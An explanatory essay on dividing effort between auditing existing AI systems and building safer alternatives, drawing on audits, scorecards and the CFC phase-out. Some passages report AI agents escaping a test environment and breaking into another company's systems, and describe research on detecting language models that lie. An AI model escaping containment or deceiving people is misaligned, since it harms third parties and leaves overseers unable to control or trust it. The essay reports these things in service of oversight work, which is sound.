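# Exposing the harms of existing AI systems or building safer alternatives: how to divide the effort

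## What exposing failures and building alternatives involve

People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to do less harm can test the systems that the public already uses and publish the failures, or they can build replacements for those systems. A group with a fixed budget has to divide it between the two, because a researcher who spends a year checking a chatbot's answers cannot spend that year training a better one.

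An *incumbent system* is an AI system already in wide use, or the company that supplies it. *Exposure* means documenting an incumbent's failures or harms and making them public. A *safer alternative* is a system or developer meant to do less harm than the incumbent while serving some of the same needs.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had a firm, Dewey Square Group, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, about 14 percent of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Such a test requires little more than access to the chatbots, a list of questions and people to check the answers. Building an alternative costs more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit working on a different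 kind of AI, in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Incumbents spend far more than that, since developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

### How the systems work

Most of the AI discussed here is built on language models. A *language model* is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, translate, summarise and do other language tasks. Its developers feed it examples during *training* instead of writing its rules by hand. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, which are called its *weights* or parameters.

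Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. The developer turns the model into a product, or system, by adding parts such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful content. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have powered it. When a test exposes a failure, the fault may lie in the model or in the parts around it.

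An *AI agent* uses tools, creates files or takes actions on websites to pursue a goal, with little or no human oversight.

A company that keeps its weights private can change or withdraw a model at any time, and outsiders can reach the model only through the company's products and interfaces. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A *fully open model* also comes with its training data and code. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), developers often call a model open when they have shared only the weights. The difference matters a lot to an outsider who wants to know what data the model learned from.

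The *frontier* is the current limit of what AI can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A *frontier lab* is a company that develops such systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Judged by performance alone, the best open-weight models are therefore within a year of the best systems.

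### Forms of exposure

An *audit* is a structured test of a system against a stated standard by someone other than its maker. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, traces the idea of auditing algorithms to a 2014 proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who borrowed it from research on discrimination. In those earlier studies, researchers sent many pairs of people who differed in one respect, such as ethnicity, to the same landlords to see whether they were treated differently. Sandvig's group proposed testing algorithms similarly, with real or simulated users, or reading their code.

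The standard can be exact. In 2020, researchers audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job candidates. The company had promised to respect the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, under which harm occurs if an employer hires one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the group with the highest hiring rate. For example, if an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply, it must hire at least 40 of every 100 women who apply. The auditors checked whether the company's own tests for the rule worked and whether an error or a malicious insider could defeat them. The company passed the audit, and it had secured 30 days to fix any fault before the auditors published their findings.

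Few auditors of frontier systems get that much cooperation. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. They propose audits with secure access to training processes, governance records and staff, and they rank audits on four levels of assurance. Current practice at its best reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. Auditors therefore need to do *re-audits*, which repeat an audit after some time to see what has changed. Actionable Auditing was a re-audit that followed Gender Shades, an audit of gender and skin-type bias in commercial AI products. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US advocacy group, hosts both.

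An *incident report* starts from harm that has already happened. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so is a hazard. They wrote the paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from news outlets. Human reviewers decide what to include in a separate AI Incidents Database.

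Incident reports can help developers prevent repeat incidents, help insurers estimate risks, reveal new risks, and show whether safeguards work, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). However, a collection of incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times the same system worked without trouble. Collections drawn from the news also leave out incidents that journalists miss.

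*Investigations* examine one system and the people it affects. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The scores came from software by the company Northpointe, and courts used such scores to help decide bail and, in some states, sentences. The reporters checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had labelled 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Northpointe rejected the method and conclusions but declined to release its exact calculations, so the reporters could judge the software only by its results.

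A *scorecard* is a published rating of several companies on the same criteria, usually repeated. One example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts had evidence on 37 indicators, gathered from public documents and a survey of the companies, and each decided how heavily to weigh it. Readers can understand the result quickly, but they can't check it as they could check a chatbot's answer about a registration deadline. Repeating the scorecard lets readers compare results over time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, led the first index in December 2024 with a C, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, and led again in 2026 with a C+.

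None of these methods forces a company to do anything. Kun breaks accountability into the power to request information, discuss it with whoever is responsible, and impose a sanction. Exposure mostly supplies information. Customers, courts and regulators can impose heavier sanctions, but in the pymetrics case the only sanction the company faced was publication. Kun also cites a warning from Abeba Birhane and colleagues about *audit-washing*, in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable when it isn't.

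### Three kinds of safer alternative

A developer can make a model differently by publishing the training data, using only material whose owners have consented, and documenting each step so that outsiders can examine it. The Olmo language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, for example, are fully open. These changes address complaints about secrecy or the use of people's work without permission. They do not by themselves make the model's answers correct, and a fully open model can still give a voter the wrong deadline.

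One way to build a safer alternative is to design a model that does something different. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how probable things are without pursuing goals of its own. Its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. The hope is that this design would remove a cause of harm. But a predictor on its own does not book a flight or repair a program, so it can do only some of what people now use AI agents for.

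The remaining option is to run the company differently. Its AI may closely resemble the incumbent's, but the company differs in who controls it and what would make it hold back a product. A *safety-focused lab* is an AI developer founded on the claim that it will build advanced AI more safely than its rivals. Nonprofits make a related claim. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio gave the organisation's purpose as "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives", so LawZero belongs in this group as well as among the new designs. Customers cannot tell from using an AI how its developer is governed, so they have to take much of it on trust or rely on auditors.

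Any kind of alternative can reduce harm through *displacement*, when users or companies switch to it from the incumbent. It can also reduce harm by example, if the incumbent copies the alternative's methods and keeps its own customers.

### When the alternative becomes the incumbent

A company started as a safer alternative can become an incumbent itself. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts that people worried about the dangers of AI helped start DeepMind and then OpenAI, and that some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more safety-conscious. Outsiders now audit and grade all three, among other companies.

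Anthropic received the highest grade in the July 2026 index, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But in the voting test that autumn, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, compared with one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both companies disputed parts of the findings. The two results are compatible because the index grades a company's safety practices, while the voting test counted errors in a product. Someone choosing between exposing harms and building alternatives therefore has to specify which harm they mean before calling any developer safer.

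### Timeline

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI as a nonprofit lab.
- May 2016: ProPublica publishes its investigation of risk scores in US courts.
- February 2018: Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru publish the Gender Shades audit.
- January 2019: Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini publish the follow-up, Actionable Auditing.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
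- February 2024: The Allen Institute for AI releases the first Olmo models.
- May 2024: The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* offers governments a common vocabulary.
- December 2024: The Future of Life Institute releases its first AI Safety Index, covering six companies.
- June 2025: Bengio launches LawZero.
- January 2026: Brundage and colleagues propose levels of assurance for audits of frontier labs.
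- July 2026: LawZero publishes a mathematical safety case for its predictor.
- July 2026: The AI Safety Index grades nine companies.
- November 2026: McQue reports the chatbots' errors on voting.

### The factual questions

The best way to divide a budget between exposing harms and building alternatives depends partly on how companies respond to exposure. They may fix the fault, fix only the part that the testers measured, or change nothing. Their rivals may or may not fix similar faults in their own systems. If exposure seldom changes what companies do, money spent on it mainly produces knowledge.

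The benefits of building alternatives are also uncertain. A nonprofit's model may attract few users and still change the industry if larger developers copy it, or it may have no effect on them. A new design may be safe but arrive too late, or cost too much, to compete with systems that improve every few months. Safety-focused labs may not stay safer, because founders make their promises when the company is small and have to keep them once it has investors and large rivals.

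The answers also depend on how long a technology and the value of work on it last. *Persistence* is how long a technology stays in use before something different replaces it, and *carry-over* is the share of a finding's or an alternative's value that survives the replacement. An audit of a chatbot that its maker retires next year keeps its value if the successor has the same fault, and loses most of it otherwise. An alternative can likewise lose most of its value if the field abandons the technique it depends on. *Lock-in*, a state in which early adoption makes a technology hard to leave even for a better one, is a reason to build early despite this risk. Where lock-in is strong, a safer system that arrives early may be worth far more than a better one that arrives after everyone has settled on a technology.

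## The case for putting exposure first

People who audit AI systems start from harm that is happening now. A safer model that arrives in three years won't help a driver who loses work today. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Our impact in 2024*, AI's harms to the public already include algorithms that fire gig workers and chatbots that produce election misinformation. The Fund pays for work that holds those responsible to account.

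A safer alternative might not help the driver even if it existed, because the driver's company chose the software. The defendants in Broward County also had no say in who calculated their risk scores. Displacement works best when the person at risk is also the customer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about companies that sell algorithmic tools to the police. They put the police first, though the people the tools are used on may want something different. Those people can't switch to another product, but they can complain, sue or vote, and they need evidence to do any of these.

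### From a failure to a response

Auditors need to know where to look for failures, and complaints help. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems such as street conditions, so an auditor who waits for complaints will miss some of the worst cases. Official testers also miss failures. For years the US standards agency, NIST, regularly tested facial recognition without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it overlooked that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

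The auditor then has to say what the system should have done. Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, rather than asking "Is there bias?" Regulators find it hard to base enforcement on the answer to a vague question.

The failure also has to be attributed to a specific organization. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count a study as an audit only if it examines an identified target, ideally one connected to a system in use. They left out studies of models that researchers had trained themselves for the purpose. A stand-in can be acceptable, as when auditors of Proctorio, which sells software for supervising online exams, tested the open-source code underneath the product. If a study names no target, a company can agree that facial recognition has a bias problem and keep selling its own system.

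Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) describe auditors giving findings to the audited company, the public, a regulator or a court. A company that receives the results privately can fix or ignore the fault without embarrassment. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) studied the effect of naming companies publicly.

Once other people have the findings, they are supposed to put pressure on AI companies. Kun compares AI companies with makers of Wi-Fi equipment, who submit to testing because nobody wants a hotspot that works with only some devices, and with car makers, who accept inspections because the law requires them. Kun thinks neither the market nor the law is yet strong enough to hold AI companies to account reliably. Exposure could strengthen both. Buyers who see that one product fails more often than another can choose the better one, which gives the maker of the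 worse one a reason to improve. Plaintiffs can use the figures in court, and legislators can quote them in hearings.

Exposure can also go wrong when a company turns an audit method into advertising. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" as measured by a civil liberties group's method. The claim did not address the legal complaints about how the company had collected its photographs of faces.

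Finally, someone has to check whether the company has fixed the problem. Raji and Buolamwini did this for the companies in Gender Shades, which Birhane and colleagues credit with real improvements to the products. Kun treats updating the AI as the purpose of the whole process, since punishment for past behaviour protects users only if it changes what the company does next. But auditors are better equipped to measure than to follow up on the results. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of auditing software, found only two tools for communicating audit results and fewer than 15 for organising action afterwards.

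### Cost, evidence and independence

Auditing is cheap compared with building an alternative. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, had an income of about €2 million in 2025. LawZero, which is building safer AI, started with more than ten times that. A funder can therefore support several auditing groups for the price of one modest attempt at an alternative. Low cost is a weak argument by itself, since an audit that changes nothing wastes the money spent on it, but it means that audits can fail quite often and still be reasonable to fund.

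Laws and lawsuits also need evidence, and regulators do not collect all of it. In *We can have retaliation against us*, Marc Faddoul, director of the Paris-based nonprofit AI Forensics, told Ströbele Romero that he was sometimes shocked by how much of this work fell to civil society. His group brings its own investigations to regulators, and regulators also send it requests, some of them unpaid. Much of the evidence concerns the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and mental health. Faddoul doubts that hiring more officials would solve the problem, because the work requires specific expertise and methods that public institutions are not good at using.

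People who build alternatives need this evidence as well. Nobody can show that a new chatbot is safer than ChatGPT on voting questions until someone has tested ChatGPT on them. This is a reason to do at least some exposure work first, however the effort is divided later.

The argument about trust has better evidence than the others, though it comes from outside AI. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. Car owners who can choose their inspectors choose lenient ones.

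Raji and colleagues apply the lesson to pymetrics, the hiring company that opened its software to academic auditors. They object that the company compromised the auditors' independence by helping to frame the questions. A company's own auditors face even more doubt. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

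None of this research concerns auditors who sell a rival product, but the same worry applies to them. A group with its own chatbot would benefit whenever a competitor's chatbot failed a test, so readers would be right to ask how the group had picked the questions.

A group that only tests systems also trains no new models. This matters to people who fear a race between developers, because even a safety-focused lab has to build powerful AI to compete. Exposure can still make AI more capable, since a company that learns where its product fails can repair it and sell a better one. A charity that does the testing for free subsidises that development. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, says it charges for-profit developers market rates for consulting where practical, to avoid subsidising them. It also caps its income from them at 10 percent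 of its revenue.

### The groups that do the work

The Algorithmic Justice League combines research with campaigning, education and exhibitions. Since Gender Shades, it has studied how travellers experience face scans at US airport security. It has also examined whether "bug bounties", the rewards software companies pay people for reporting security flaws, could work for algorithmic harms. Its researchers have proposed a federal office for facial recognition, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. The research it lists includes no AI product meant to replace the ones it criticises.

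AlgorithmWatch, established in 2017, had an average of 27 employees in 2025. According to AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026), grants made up about 96 percent of its income, while lectures and studies brought in €2,435. Two thirds of its spending went to wages and other staff costs. It also supports other investigators. In 2024 it gave eight journalists coaching and a stipend of €7,200 to report on subjects such as the effect of streaming algorithms on musicians, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026).

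An organisation that sells almost nothing doesn't have to please customers, but it may have to please donors. AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* lists three foundations and a German federal ministry that each provided more than a tenth of its budget in 2025.

AI Forensics builds tools for auditing platforms rather than alternatives to the systems it investigates. Claudio Agosti and Faddoul founded the group in 2021, and its *About us* page lists a team of 15. Its software imitates users and records what a platform shows them, and the group releases the tools free so that others can run audits. In 2023, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, later called Copilot, using automated browsers to ask it questions about elections from several locations in Germany and Switzerland. A third of the answers contained factual errors.

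Philanthropy and grants provided 82 percent of the group's budget that year and contracts 18 percent, according to AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2023* (2024). The group's largest funder had abruptly changed its model, and other foundations had to fill the gap. Faddoul also complains that EU research money usually funds three-year projects by groups of ten or more organisations, when nobody can predict three years ahead which system will need investigating.

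METR, a US nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of frontier models, relies much more on cooperation from the developers. Some of its staff contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier audits. In August 2026, three of its researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR does not offer models that compete with the ones it tests.

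### What outsiders cannot see

Groups that keep their distance from AI companies may be unable to find the failures that matter most. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's safety test, or whether the company softened a bad result. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, when outsiders cannot query it.

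Testing a public product also carries legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch with legal action. AI Forensics contributed evidence to the case in which the EU fined the social network X. Faddoul says that after the fine, the US Department of Justice obtained the investigation file and leaked it with the group's names in it. He wants a legal safe harbour for research in the public interest, and Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted protections for good-faith auditors.

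Auditors who work without a company's permission have the advantage of surprise. In a study of 205 English hospitals, cited by Raji and colleagues, patients found the wards cleaner during periods when inspections took place. A company that can't tell the auditor from its other users can't prepare for the audit. AI Forensics says that official data channels leave out how recommendations develop, and that it has more confidence in data it collects from what an ordinary user sees on screen.

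Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far the objection about access holds. They trained small neural networks to carry out audits, varying how much of the target model's internal activity each network received, how many queries it had to work with, and its size, which stood for computing power.

One task was to estimate a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. Across 1,650 small models, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 points when the auditing network was reasonably large. Access to the internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which an outsider can collect with enough time and money for queries. Ordinary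 sampling arithmetic gives a typical error of around 10 points for an auditor who sends 50 random cases from each group to a model that approves about half of them. With 5,000 from each group, the error falls to about 1 point.

The results were very different when the researchers simulated a dishonest developer, who answered some queries with the model's response to another input. On a detection scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditing networks that received only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. Full access to the model's internals raised the average to roughly 0.7.

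Detectors of lies told by language models scored well even with limited access. In tests on four open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, detectors given 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internals averaged 0.90. Detectors that could also see one internal layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. But the detectors had learned from models that were told to lie. On other kinds of lies, even the detectors with the most data and full access averaged 0.67.

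These are laboratory results, mostly from tiny models and artificial data, and the exact numbers will not hold for a frontier system. The pattern still answers part of the objection well. A group worried about wrong voting information or discrimination in hiring can do a lot from outside the model, and should spend its money on queries and people to check the answers. To detect deceptive AI, a group needs access to the model's internals, and even then its detector may miss new kinds of lies.

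Goyal and colleagues propose that auditors negotiate by asking for more data or computing power if a company refuses to open its model. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that auditors can have little bargaining power. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. This was the only outside investigation, and California's law on frontier developers did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

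## The case for putting alternatives first

METR's researchers could explain how OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment, but they had no other kind of agent to offer. People who favour building alternatives think that many of AI's failures come from the way companies make it, and that fixing them one at a time leaves the cause in place. LawZero calls the current approach to building frontier AI "dangerously flawed". It argues that the systems are opaque and that their training produces *misaligned* behaviour, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend.

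People who build alternative AI systems disagree about what is wrong with the incumbents. The Allen Institute for AI publishes what other developers keep secret, while Anthropic's founders wanted a more careful company. But these builders all want to give people something to switch to. Few customers will give up a product they depend on because of an audit, and few officials will force them to.

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. They argue for starting early because effective safety mechanisms will become harder to add as AI becomes a deeper part of medicine, finance and defence.

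### Four ways an alternative could reduce harm

*Displacement* reduces harm in proportion to how many users move and how much safer the new system is. If an alternative makes half as many errors as the incumbent and wins 1 percent of its users, it removes only half a percent of the errors. A small developer can't reduce harm much this way unless it grows or serves people who face unusually high risks.

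An alternative can also show that a safer method is possible. Companies often defend a harmful practice by claiming the product would not work without it. A working counterexample weakens this excuse even if hardly anyone uses it, and it makes legislators less afraid that they are demanding the impossible. But the counterexample has to be good enough. If a developer trains a small model only on material whose owners have consented, a larger company can still say the method would fail for a frontier model.

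A ready alternative also reduces what a company would lose by switching. A company that discovers a serious fault in its technology has a strong motive to explain the fault away if it has nothing else to sell. If it could move to another technology without losing most of its business, it could more easily take the evidence seriously.

Finally, alternatives supply *shared material for research*. Goyal and colleagues could look inside language models for signs of lying because the developers had released the weights. Such material can stay useful even if nobody adopts the model. Anyone can also use it, including companies seeking to make their own systems more capable.

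### Giving labs something to switch to

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made the argument about switching costs in 2025. He wanted people to develop safer technology so that frontier labs could respond to signs of misalignment at lower cost.

Suppose a company thinks its system will cause a disaster with probability *p*. The disaster would cost the company *H*, and abandoning the system would cost *C*. A company that cares only about money will abandon the system if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. With a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $100 million, so the company will keep a system that would cost $500 million to abandon. If an alternative preserves most of its revenue and reduces the cost of switching to $50 million, the company will switch. Exposure can raise the company's estimate of *p*, fines or lawsuits can raise *H*, and Demski's proposal would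 lower *C*.

Demski thought researchers could build the alternative by making small changes to today's generative AI, by trying to turn infra-Bayesianism, an existing mathematical theory of decision-making, into a working system, or by starting again with a new theory. He thought the choice depended partly on how much time was left. He also suggested avoiding training that rewards an AI for the results of long chains of actions, and building tools that help people express their own thoughts, like a very good autocomplete. As a goal, he suggested building a system that does better on several of the existing demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, without tuning it to the measurements.

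Critics replied that a safer design would be very hard to make competitive. An older post, *Reshaping the AI Industry*, argues that developers probably wouldn't adopt even a complete solution to alignment if it raised the computing power needed for training by just 10 percent. Demski told the critics that researchers know roughly how much money an AI experiment of a given size needs, and that a strong enough safety case might help them raise it.

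Another objection was that a design started from scratch would arrive too late. One critic thought it at least 80 percent likely that language models with some additions would lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within about five years. Another participant thought it more likely than not that this would take more than 15 years. A third argued that even an unfinished line of research could be useful, because future AI systems could help people complete it. That argument favours starting some theoretical work now, but it doesn't mean that the work will produce a usable product in time.

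A sceptic then asked for an example of humanity deliberately moving to a safer technology that was significantly less competitive. Someone suggested stable explosives and medicines with fewer side effects, but buyers had ordinary reasons to prefer those once they worked well. Others pointed out that governments impose safety rules even though the rules make many products less competitive. The sceptic clarified that the safer technology should rest on a different design principle and that people should have developed it on purpose to avoid a public harm. Solar power seemed the best example, though the sceptic doubted that policy deserved much of the credit.

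The list of technologies people had turned away from included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Their history is a good test of the dispute because CFC makers knew of possible substitutes years before governments agreed to act, and the substitutes for the most important uses cost more than CFCs.

### How substitutes replaced CFCs

In 1928, engineers at General Motors identified CFCs as a safer alternative to the toxic or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

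Substitutes for CFC spray cans came before regulation. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, recount that SC Johnson stopped using CFCs and advertised that it had. Others followed, and almost every American company had switched by the time US agencies banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. Roll-on deodorants and pump sprays already existed, and some of the replacements were cheaper.

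The proof had much less effect abroad. European spray makers denied that alternatives were available, although their own products in the United States contained no CFCs. By 1987, competitors and regulators had been able to see a working alternative for about a decade, but cosmetic and convenience sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they could do.

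Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, wrote in a 1986 position statement that it had identified several suitable compounds by 1980. It said that neither the market nor regulation had given it an incentive to develop them, and that with one it would need about five years to produce them in volume. Dugoua (2023) reports in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that manufacturers had dropped their research around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation that would make customers pay the higher price.

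In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that the company had commercial reasons as well as scientific and political ones. CFCs had become barely profitable and substitutes promised higher margins, but the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting the cheaper CFCs. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve CFC production and use by 1998 and restricted trade with countries outside the agreement.

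Writers disagree about whether the substitutes made the treaty possible or resulted from it. Dialogue Earth takes the first view. It notes that in 1980 DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute, and argues that the company backed regulation because it saw a market for such products.

Dugoua tested the other view by counting US patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. She compared them with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, since chemical research might have grown anyway. After 1987, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400 percent on the earlier average of 5.4. A second method, which treated the 14 as a group and compared them with a weighted mix of other chemicals that matched them more closely, gave an increase of about 135 percent.

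She also checked whether companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable. If they had, patent filings should have jumped soon after the signing, but they rose gradually. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* supports her reading, since company officials were still saying in 1988 that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away.

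The size of the effect is uncertain, and patents measure research effort better than they measure usable products. Dugoua's estimates also include the effects of later amendments and national laws. Still, they fit DuPont's own account well. Chemists had candidates before the treaty, and companies did most of the expensive work of adapting them afterwards.

The candidate substitutes gave DuPont a reason to support a treaty, and governments a reason to think that companies could meet its targets. The treaty then created a market for alternatives. According to MIT Technology Review, its clear timetable let companies predict demand. As research reduced the expected cost of giving up CFCs, governments could agree more easily on stricter rules, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50 percent cut into a complete ban. Companies also shared the cost of testing the new chemicals for toxicity,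 which avoided duplicate work and helped persuade regulators.

CFCs are therefore quite a good example of what the sceptic asked for, because the world gave up a cheap technology for substitutes that cost several times as much. But the history supports only part of Demski's argument. DuPont had substitutes for years but did not switch, because they were too expensive for a company acting alone. The ozone hole and the threat of regulation led it to switch.

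Companies, rather than charities, developed the CFC substitutes. For-profit organisations received more than 96 percent of the patents, and Dugoua knew of no grant or subsidy programme for the research. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that DuPont's profits from CFCs rose by 50 percent in 1987, and that the company promised to spend most of them on alternatives. A funder who wanted to repeat this success in AI would have good reason to pay for evidence of harm and an early search for possible alternatives, and to hope that regulation would make the industry pay for the rest.

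AI may be a harder case. CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so a large increase in their price made little difference to the buyer. Training is a much larger part of the cost of a frontier model. The chemists also had a fixed target, because refrigerators needed much the same coolant properties every year, while a safer AI design has to catch up with systems that keep improving.

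The later history is also a reason not to rely on one substitute. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for a new solvent from DuPont. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017, only about 15 percent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to other fluorinated chemicals. The rest had moved to different technologies, been reduced through better containment, or disappeared. Many of the fluorinated replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

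### The limits of testing

RESI argues for building alternatives on grounds that do not depend on how companies react to exposure. It calls testing "crucial for finding failures" but says that tests cannot rule out important classes of problems.

One reason to put alternatives first is that auditors can't test every input to an existing system. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test, so an auditor has to take a sample and infer the rest. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions produce no failures, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A system that answers 10 million such questions a day could still fail almost 10,000 times. The inference also holds only for questions like those in the sample, and an attacker will look for unusual ones.

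RESI argues that AI should be *safe by design*. Developers would specify a safety property in advance and achieve it with a mechanism whose guarantees they can analyse before release. The model is modern cryptography. People used to invent codes, watch others break them and patch the weaknesses. Later researchers defined what makes a code secure and built schemes that provably met the definition under stated assumptions. Such a proof covers every attack that fits the definition, including ones nobody has thought of, but it stops being useful if the assumptions are false.

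In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building AI that provably meets specified requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. In practice, such guarantees are easiest to get for ordinary software. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes having an AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. A much simpler program checks the proof and rejects failed attempts, so users don't have to trust the AI. Attempts succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for such checks, and 27 percent of the time in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

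The difficulty is in writing the specification. It is much harder to state exactly what it means for an AI not to manipulate someone than what it means to sort a list. In a discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, a commenter with experience of cryptographic proofs asks how anyone would define whether a person or an AI had been "subverted", and fears that people will trust a design and then discover a mistake in the proof or the definition. The new research organisation announced in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* treats a proof of safety as the ideal but expects to settle "well short" of it.

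RESI is right about what tests can establish, and this matters most for failures that would be unacceptable even once. A clean audit is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, so people who worry mainly about catastrophes have a good reason to fund research on safety guarantees, although that research may fail. The argument does not support fully open models or more careful companies, because neither offers such a guarantee.

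Testing is often enough for common failures. Testers can find that a chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline, and check later whether its maker has reduced the error rate, without a mathematical proof. RESI itself describes its work as a complement to evaluation and to safeguards for existing models.

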